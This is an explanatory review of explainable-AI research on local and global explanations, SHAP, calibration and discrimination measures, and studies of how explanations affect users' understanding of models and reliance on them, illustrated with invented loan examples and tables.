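# Showing Users How an AI Model Behaves Overall and How Uncertain It Is

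## What one explanation leaves out

Many AI models produce outputs that people use to make decisions. A bank's model forecasts whether an applicant will repay a loan, a hospital's model estimates whether a patient will soon return, and a chatbot answers a question about the law. Explainable AI research tries to make such models understandable to their users. For deep neural networks, the most common kind of explanation covers a single output. But a loan officer who uses a model every day also needs to know where it tends to go wrong and how much to doubt a given forecast, and an explanation of one forecast may not help with either.

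### Reasons, overall behaviour and the chance of error

A *local explanation* describes why a model gave one particular output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example "Why did my loan get rejected?" and notes that answering this question does not lead to an understanding of the whole system. LIME, a well-known method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), produces local explanations by approximating a complex model around a single input with a simpler model that people can read.

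A *global explanation* describes how a model behaves over a whole set of inputs. The survey *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) describes one form, a small decision tree that states the most important rules implicit in a larger model. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) calls local and global "fuzzy concepts" because an explanation can hold for one input, a handful of similar ones or a large share of all inputs. According to *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), it is not always clear how a model's interpretability at the two levels correlates, so a user cannot count on getting one from the other.

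The LIME paper distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. It offered a single explanation for judging a prediction and a selection of several for judging the model. Explanations from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features of the input, can also be combined to give a picture of the whole model.

A user may also want to know how likely this particular output is to be wrong. The usual aid is *model confidence*, the probability of being correct that a model assigns to its own answer. Another is a prediction set, a list of possible answers in place of a single one. Software can work out a model's reasons from the model alone, but measuring how often the model is wrong requires inputs with known right answers.

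In an invented example, a bank tests its model on 1,000 past loans with known outcomes, and the model predicts 900 of them correctly. Of the borrowers, 800 were salaried and 200 were self-employed.

| Borrowers | Loans | Correct forecasts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Self-employed | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Self-employed borrowers make up a fifth of the loans and account for 60 of the 100 errors. Suppose the model forecasts that a self-employed applicant will default, and a local explanation lists a low declared income and a short credit history as the main reasons. The list may accurately describe what led to the forecast, but it leaves out the 60 earlier errors. A loan officer could read a thousand such lists without discovering that the model is less accurate for self-employed borrowers, because none of them shows whether the borrower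 actually defaulted.

The 90% figure doesn't show how accurate the model is for self-employed borrowers either. With 100 errors in total, the model could be right on anything from 50% of these borrowers (if every error fell on them) to all of them (if none did). The figure also understates the chance of error for the applicant at the desk, which is 30% once the officer knows that the applicant is self-employed, compared with 10% for a loan she knows nothing about.

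### Mental models

Whatever the bank shows her, the officer will form some idea of when to believe the model. Researchers call this a *mental model*, a user's picture of what a system can do and where it fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) focuses on one part of it, the user's idea of the AI's "error boundary", which separates the inputs the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Where the officer is mistaken about this boundary, she will accept some wrong recommendations or override some right ones.

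Some boundaries are easier to learn than others. Bansal and colleagues call a boundary parsimonious if a few features are enough to describe it, and non-stochastic if those features cleanly separate errors from successes. A model that always fails on young patients with low blood pressure, and never on anyone else, has a boundary that is both. The boundary in the loan example is parsimonious but stochastic. The officer can remember that "self-employed" is the feature to watch for and still not know which 60 of the 200 forecasts to reject. A boundary can be stochastic because the model uses features that the person cannot see, because the model has simplified, or because the outcome depends partly on chance.

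A user's good mental model can also go out of date when the system changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by the same group, describes a hypothetical doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor is now wrong to trust it on them.

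### Reliance

*Overreliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. All three are behaviors. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance from trust, which is a state of mind, and point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

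The definition of appropriate reliance judges each decision by its outcome, so an officer who accepts a forecast with a 95% chance of being right has "overrelied" if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this confuses forming a correct belief about how often the model is right with deciding whether to follow it in a given case. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the model when the two disagree, and compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Part of the shortfall comes from following the model too often or too rarely overall, and the rest from following it in the wrong cases.

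Three imaginary loan officers show how much the choice of cases matters. Working alone, each would be right on 85% of loans of either kind, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. One accepts every forecast. The other two each ignore the model on 200 loans, but they choose those loans differently. The expected results for the 1,000 loans are as follows, where *team accuracy* is the share of final decisions that a person with the model's help gets right.

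| How the officer works | Agreement with the model | Decisions matching a wrong forecast | Decisions departing from a right forecast | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every forecast | 100% | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Ignores the model on the 200 self-employed | 92.8% | 49 | 21 | 93% |
| Ignores the model on 200 loans at random | 95.6% | 83 | 27 | 89% |

The officer who knows which group the model performs poorly on does better than the model, but the officer who rejects its predictions at random does worse than if she had accepted them all.

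*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several criteria in use for overreliance, and whether the first officer relies on the model too much depends on which one is applied. Under one, her reliance is excessive because her acceptance rate of 100% exceeds the model's accuracy of 90%. Under another, reliance is excessive when a person accepts wrong forecasts more readily than right ones, and she does not, since she accepts all of both.

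### Measures that can disagree

To find out whether an explanation helped, researchers can measure quite different things. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes how satisfied users are, how well they understand the system, whether they trust and rely on it appropriately, and how well the person and system perform together.

Satisfaction and stated trust come from questionnaires. A user can be satisfied with a clear explanation of a wrong forecast. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that a user can put great trust in a system mainly because it tends to agree with her. She can also depend on a system she does not much trust.

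Agreement, the share of final decisions that match the model's output, at least measures behaviour, but it reveals little about the quality of those decisions. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) describe a model that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. Team accuracy is 100% if she departs from the model only where it is wrong, but 33.3% if she departs from it only where it is right. For the loan model, with 90% accuracy and 90% agreement, team accuracy can range from 80% to 100%.

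A person can agree with a model without relying on it. The second officer in the table matches the model on about 128 of the 200 loans on which she ignored it, because two judges of the same loan often reach the same view. Many researchers therefore ask people for an answer before and after they see the model's, and count how often they switch. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures based on this method. Among cases where the person was at first wrong and the model was right, *relative AI reliance* is the share in which she switched to the right answer. Among cases where she was at first right and the model was wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share in which she kept her answer.

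All this suits a model that returns one label much better than it suits a chatbot. A reader may keep one paragraph of a chatbot's answer and discard the next, or absorb its framing over several turns without ever accepting a recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that measuring agreement or switching can capture this. Records of conversations have a similar limit. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classify a user as accepting an answer if she proceeds without visibly checking or challenging it. They warn that this classification does not show that she privately trusted the answer or successfully verified it.

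Banks and hospitals ultimately care about team accuracy, but it mixes the user's judgement with the model's. The officer who accepts everything reaches 90% without using any judgement of her own. A user may also predict a model's errors and gain nothing from it. Suppose an officer knows exactly how weak the model is on self-employed borrowers, but is herself right on only 60% of them. If she overrides the model on those cases, team accuracy falls to 88%. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites an argument that neither subjective ratings nor tests of users' mental models are good predictors of how well an explanation works in a team. That is a reason to measure the team's performance directly, but a test of what users can predict is still the better guide to what they have learned about the model.

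### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores need measures of their own. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers: of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

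$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins and |*B*ₘ| the number of answers in bin *m*. An error of zero is perfect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) note in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that the formula does not show the direction of the gaps, so an error above zero may reflect overconfidence, underconfidence or both.

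*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model can be overconfident throughout and still have a high AUC.

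Conversely, a model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy match. Its AUC is 0.5, because every comparison between a correct and an incorrect answer is a tie. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use a similar case in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to argue that calibration alone is not enough to eliminate a model's errors, since a user who sees the same number every time cannot tell which answers to doubt.

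The loan model could report 90% confidence in every forecast, or 95% in forecasts for salaried borrowers and 70% in those for the self-employed. Both schemes have an ECE of zero over the 1,000 loans, but only the second would alert an officer to the weak group. Its AUC is about 0.72, compared with 0.5 for the uniform scheme. Calibration measured over all the loans therefore fails to reveal the weak group, as overall accuracy does. Among self-employed borrowers alone, the uniform scheme reports 90% confidence when only 70% of forecasts are correct, a calibration error of 0.20.

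## Reading a whole model from explanations of single predictions

Explanation software often explains one prediction at a time and leaves people to work out how the model behaves in general. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people with little knowledge of AI do this. It used explanations from SHAP, which *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) still describes as a standard tool for explaining trained models.

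### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP begins with a base value, usually the model's average prediction. It then gives each feature of the input a positive or negative contribution, so that the base value and the contributions add up to the model's output:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(x)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the output for input *x*, φ₀ is the base value, *n* is the number of features and φᵢ(*x*) is the contribution of feature *i*. In the loan data that Chromik and colleagues used, the base value was a 32% risk of default. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

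The contributions are Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. If we learn an applicant's features one at a time, each feature changes the average forecast for applicants who match what we know so far, and we credit the feature with that change. The size of the change depends on the order in which we learn the features, so a feature's contribution is the average change over every possible order.

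Suppose a bank's model uses only two features, and equal numbers of applicants fall into each of four groups. It forecasts these risks of default:

| | Town | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 40% | 20% |
| Self-employed | 10% | 70% |

The average forecast, or base value, is 35%. Ana is self-employed and lives in the countryside, so her forecast is 70%. If we first learn that she is self-employed, the average forecast rises from 35% to 40%, a change of 5 points. If we already know that she lives in the countryside, learning that she is self-employed raises the forecast from 45% to 70%, a change of 25 points. Her self-employment contributes the average of these two changes, 15 points. For Ben, who is self-employed in a town, the two changes are +5 and −15 points, so his self-employment contributes −5 points.

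| Applicant | Base value | Self-employed | Location | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (countryside) | 35% | +15 | +20 | 70% |
| Ben (town) | 35% | −5 | −20 | 10% |

A loan officer who has read only Ana's explanation might conclude that the model treats self-employment as a risk, which would be wrong for Ben. Both explanations are accurate. They differ because the model has learned an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

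A contribution of zero can also mislead. Carla is salaried and lives in a town, and her forecast is 40%. Her location lowers the average forecast by 10 points if SHAP adds it first and raises it by 10 points if SHAP adds it second. SHAP averages these two effects, so her location gets a contribution of zero. Yet if Carla moved to the countryside, her forecast would fall to 20%.

### What people learned from the explanations

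Participants in the study by Chromik and colleagues played private lenders on a crowd-lending website. A model forecast the risk of default from seven features. It was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests at a time. Each cell was red if its feature had raised the forecast risk and blue if the feature had lowered it, with stronger colours for larger contributions. Participants could load another 16 requests, or edit an invented request and see how the forecast changed.

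Forty people from a university mailing list worked through the study with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers did it alone. The crowd workers first looked at forecasts without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations, wrote an account of how the model worked, took a test and saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they thought they also understood the effects of particular values and the interactions between them.

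| Average self-rating after... | Moderated (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing forecasts only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants read a loan request and predicted which of five bands the model's forecast would fall into. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three requests. Someone guessing at random would get 1.86 right on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66. People had therefore learned something about the model, but still got most questions wrong.

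By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations. Chromik and colleagues see this as an *illusion of explanatory depth*, a term the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced in 2002 for people's belief that they understand a complex thing, such as a bicycle or a crossbow, more deeply than they do. The illusion tends to shrink when people have to explain the thing in detail. In the moderated group, writing an explanation was enough to lower the ratings. The crowd workers, who had spent 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations compared with the moderated group's 9.8, stayed confident until they saw their scores.

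It is less clear how much of the illusion came from SHAP. The crowd workers rated themselves 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and the explanations added only 0.42. Nobody took the test without first seeing explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations made people better or worse at predicting the model. Disappointment with a hard test may also explain part of the final drop, since crowd workers tended to lower their ratings even after getting five of the eight questions right.

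Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of where they went wrong. They scanned the colours for patterns, formed a rule, and then looked for requests that broke it. One decided that the forecast followed credit history regardless of the other features, and later found an exception. Exceptions led several participants to compare pairs of requests or to change one feature at a time. All six noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some remembered a striking combination, such as self-employment in a rural area, and overlooked the effect of another feature. Others assumed that raising a feature's value must always push the forecast in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not.

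### Averaging the contributions

Some of these participants wanted the software to group similar requests so they could see which combinations of features had consistent effects. SHAP's software offers a much simpler summary. It ranks features by the average size of their contributions to all the predictions, ignoring whether each contribution is positive or negative.

Ignoring the sign keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling out, but it also hides the direction of the effect. In the four-group example, employment contributes 15 points in the countryside and 5 in town, positive for some applicants and negative for others. Location contributes 20 points for the self-employed and nothing for the salaried. Both features average 10 points, so the chart would have two bars of equal length, without showing that self-employment counts against Ana and in favour of Ben.

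Averages also make rare effects look small. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants have been bankrupt. Bankruptcy adds 49 points to each of their forecasts, and its absence takes 1 point off everyone else's, so the average size of its contribution is 1.96 points. A feature that adds 3 points for half the applicants and subtracts 3 for the other half averages 3, so it ranks above bankruptcy even though it moves each forecast by only 3 points.

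*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared ranking features by the average size of their contributions with other ways of ranking them, using a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by average size but second by range, the gap between its highest and lowest contributions, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by average size but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a smaller average contribution than capital gain (0.43 compared with 0.73) but were in the top three for 34% of people.

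The researchers first interviewed ten developers who used explanation software, and all ten relied on the usual ranking somewhere in their work. Seven came back for a second study. They looked at a model with the usual ranking and described what it had learned and how they would debug it. They then repeated this with three other rankings, which ordered features by the range, the range without the most extreme 5% at either end, and the share of cases in which a feature was in the top three.

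The extra rankings made the developers less sure that they understood the model. Five of the seven looked for features whose rank changed between charts and tried to find out why. One worked out that outliers had pushed capital gain up the usual ranking. Another, working with a mortality risk model, found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was probably a data error. The developers' main complaint was that comparing four charts takes time, and one said that people in industry might skip the comparison.

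Okeson and colleagues hoped to reduce overconfidence, and the interviews suggest that they did. But everyone saw the usual ranking first, so some of the doubts may have come just from looking at the same model a second time. The study also had no test like the one Chromik and colleagues used, so it doesn't show whether the developers' revised picture was more accurate.

### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

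A ranking by average size is harmless if readers notice that it doesn't show the direction of each feature's effect. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice such gaps. They showed 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts the risk of chronic disease. These were a chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary, the model's full structure, and a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the result.

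For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". They could check one statement against the explanation. The other was about something the explanation left out, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For the importance chart, for example, the second statement was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The chart showed how much the model used each feature, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk.

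People judged statements better when the explanation contained the answer than when it did not. On the statements they could check, 85% were right with the two-feature map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full structure. People found the map and the chart easiest to understand, but these were also among the explanations most likely to mislead them. Counterfactuals misled people least, but even with these only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer. Many thought the two features in the suggested change were the most important ones. That does not follow, because a small change in a minor feature can be enough to change the prediction in a borderline case.

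With the importance chart and the full structure, people who wrongly filled in the missing information were more confident than those who saw that it was missing. But someone who is simply unsure may also choose "cannot infer" and get credit for it, which weakens this comparison. This may also make the counterfactuals look better than they were, since participants found them hard to understand. It does not explain the main result, because participants chose "cannot infer" on fewer than two of their eight statements on average, when it was correct on four.

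### Predicting outputs from SHAP and similar explanations

Researchers now often judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. Both test knowledge of the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, so someone who knows the right answer can still mispredict the model's output.

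Forward simulation can be too easy if people can see the SHAP contributions for the test case. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's decisions about, for example, the quality of a wine. Everyone who saw bars showing signed contributions ended up adding them and choosing the side with the larger total. This works because the contributions add up to the output by design, and it requires no knowledge of how the model treats acidity or alcohol. When the bars were missing, participants tried to recall them from earlier wines. The example of Ana and Ben shows how this kind of recall can go wrong.

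*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used explanations that people could not simply add up. Its 200 participants saw line graphs with a highlighted stretch and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. They had 20 practice rounds with feedback and 20 test rounds without it. The researchers wrote the AI's rule themselves, so they could set how much of the highlighting fell in the right place at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

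Participants predicted the AI's choices less accurately when the explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance, and some of these described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and users outside an experiment rarely know whether an explanation is fully correct.

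A written summary may not make SHAP values easier to use. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this with a language model in place of a human reader. The language model was given a forecast with its SHAP values and had to predict whether the output would rise, fall or stay about the same after changes to the three most influential features. It was right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% when it also had a written explanation, a difference small enough to be chance. Both figures are only modestly better than the 47% it would have scored by always answering "rise." Written summaries can also introduce errors. In an example from Musicco and colleagues, a language model listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had pushed the prediction the other way.

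### Language models' explanations of themselves

A chatbot can explain its own answers in ordinary language, and readers may generalise from those explanations too. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to say that starfish swim. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

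In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanation of one answer helped people predict another. The 28 participants saw a yes/no question with the answer from GPT-4, a model from 2023, and predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 15 correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may come from seeing the question a second time. The explanations helped when they contained a criterion that applied directly to the new question. At other times, a persuasive detail led a participant to abandon a correct prediction.

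Tests of newer models have mostly used other AI models as the readers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

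$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and *A* is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the explanation has closed a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction, so the NSG is 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, corresponding to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

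These explanations were useful on average, but 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, left all five predictors wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Gains were smallest on moral dilemmas like this one, where NSG averaged 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes cases.

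An explanation can also help a predictor without revealing much about the particular model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Most of the benefit remained, with the NSG for the GPT-5 family falling only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

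*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the same pattern with three small models from 2024 that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised an AI's accuracy at predicting the model's answers by 18 to 24 points. Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised it by only 3 to 4 points. But reasoning from one model, Llama 3, raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama 3's own answers and by 18 for the other models' answers, so much of what the predictor learned was evidently about the passage.

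People may not benefit as these AI predictors did, since the AI predictor's yes/no predictions in the GPT-4 study matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time. The benefit also depends on the kind of question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, and found that explanations from two Qwen models gave five AI predictors no advantage over the transcript alone. The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the model's behaviour.

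## Explanations that made people accept wrong answers

An explanation that teaches someone little about a model can still affect whether she accepts its answer. Many researchers have hoped that explanations would help people catch a model's mistakes by letting them see when its reasons are bad. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Explanations did not make the workers' decisions more accurate than a simple confidence score did. On two of the three tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people do worse when the AI was wrong.

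### A model about as accurate as its users

Several earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues looked at eight of them and found that the model was more accurate than the people in every one. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the model is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their results, so a gain doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

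To avoid this problem, the researchers chose questions on which the participants and the model, RoBERTa (a language model from 2019), were about equally accurate. In two tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews were positive or negative, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. The model was right on 84% of the reviews, and people in pilot tests had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. The third task had 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the US law school admission test, on which the model scored 65% and people 67%.

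About 100 people completed each version of each task, and they learned after every question whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so copying the AI was not enough to earn it. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation of that answer, or explanations of the AI's two most likely answers. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. No software could produce reasonable explanations for the law questions, so the researchers wrote short arguments themselves.

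On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time when working alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Adding explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two. But on the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the overall figures don't show.

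Some arithmetic shows how the second effect can disappear from a total. In a task with two possible answers, an explanation changes team accuracy by

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,w$$

where *p* is the model's accuracy, *r* is the rise in how often people accept its right answers, and *w* is the rise in how often they accept its wrong ones. Suppose the model is right 84% of the time, and an explanation raises acceptance by 1 percentage point for right answers and 5 points for wrong ones. Team accuracy goes up by 0.04 points, which no experiment of this size could detect, even though people have become noticeably worse at catching errors.

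The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants soon learned to discount its advice. Of the book participants, 30% said in written comments that they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the law questions.

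The researchers also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which added an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. For each set of reviews, the low-confidence half contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes but also 18 right answers, so participants who became more doubtful still had to work out which seven were wrong.

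### Why a wrong answer can be convincing

An explanation can persuade people in two ways, whether or not the answer is right. It can make the AI seem competent, because people assume that a system that gives reasons probably knows what it is doing. It can also present only the evidence for the AI's answer and leave out the evidence against it.

One of the book reviews opened with praise but ended negatively, and the AI wrongly classified it as positive. A reader who sees only the praise highlighted may stop there and miss the ending. For the law questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option in the same style, so the reasons for a wrong answer sounded much like those for a right one. In a sample of comments from participants who had seen the explanations, 42% said they had used them, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

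Some evidence also suggests that people are persuaded by explanations they have barely read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted which university students would drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final choice. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI who saw text explanations, the figures were 77% and 73%. The text made these people much more willing to change their minds, but hardly any better at judging when the AI was right.

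In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's answer and explanation. The researchers hid in one explanation an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation failed to follow the instruction. But this was the easiest case, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. People took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them.

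These results are only suggestive. Spillner and colleagues had planned a different analysis and turned to this one after so many people missed the hidden instruction. The comparison between formats is also imperfect because the group without explanations saw answers from a scripted AI, while the groups with text or bar charts saw a real model's answers.

Newer language models can write fluent reasons for almost any answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to predict people's incomes and whether students would pass a course. The 320 participants saw the prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. An exploratory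 analysis found that the more persuasive explanations may also have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

People may also become more confident in their decisions without making better ones. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but even with explanations they did not make good use of its advice.

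### Summaries that hide what a model uses

Global explanations can mislead people too. Developers often make one by fitting a short list of rules to a complex model's outputs. They then measure its *fidelity*, the share of inputs for which the rules and the model give the same output:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr\left[E(x) = B(x)\right]$$

Here *E*(*x*) is the output of the rules for input *x*, and *B*(*x*) is the output of the model. Rules can have high fidelity even if they use different features from the model. In a town where everyone in the north belongs to one ethnic group and everyone in the south to another, a model that rejects loan applicants from the northern group because of their ethnicity would match the rule "reject everyone from the north" perfectly, even if the model never used an address. The rule and the model would differ only for someone who lived among the other group, and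 the data contain no such person.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, used this weakness to make an objectionable model look acceptable. They first showed 47 law students the 37 features in a set of US bail records and asked which ones a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and missed court dates, and unanimously ruled out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students had favoured.

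They also wrote three summaries of this model, each using a different set of features. Forty-one of the students, in groups of about ten, saw either the model's actual rules or one of the summaries and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
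| Summary with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with jail and missed court dates only, of the four | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups were small, but the difference between about 10% and 70% or more is very large. It appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the summaries showed correlations, not causes. The students' comments also suggest that they decided mainly by looking for race and gender.

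This misplaced trust differs from the kind that Bansal and colleagues measured. The students made no bail decisions, and the model was equally accurate in every group, but they approved of a model that almost everyone who saw how it worked rejected. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the summaries to mislead, so the study shows what a dishonest developer could do, not how often ordinary summaries have this effect. Letting people ask questions may help. Six more students could request different views of the model, such as its rules for defendants of each race, and only one of them trusted it.

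### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people accept wrong answers partly because checking them is too much work. A person with an AI's answer can accept it, solve the problem herself, or use the explanation to check it. If checking takes about as long as solving the problem, the explanation saves her no time, and she may just accept the answer. On this view, the review task was too easy for explanations to be worth using, and the arguments about the law questions were too hard to check.

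The researchers tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

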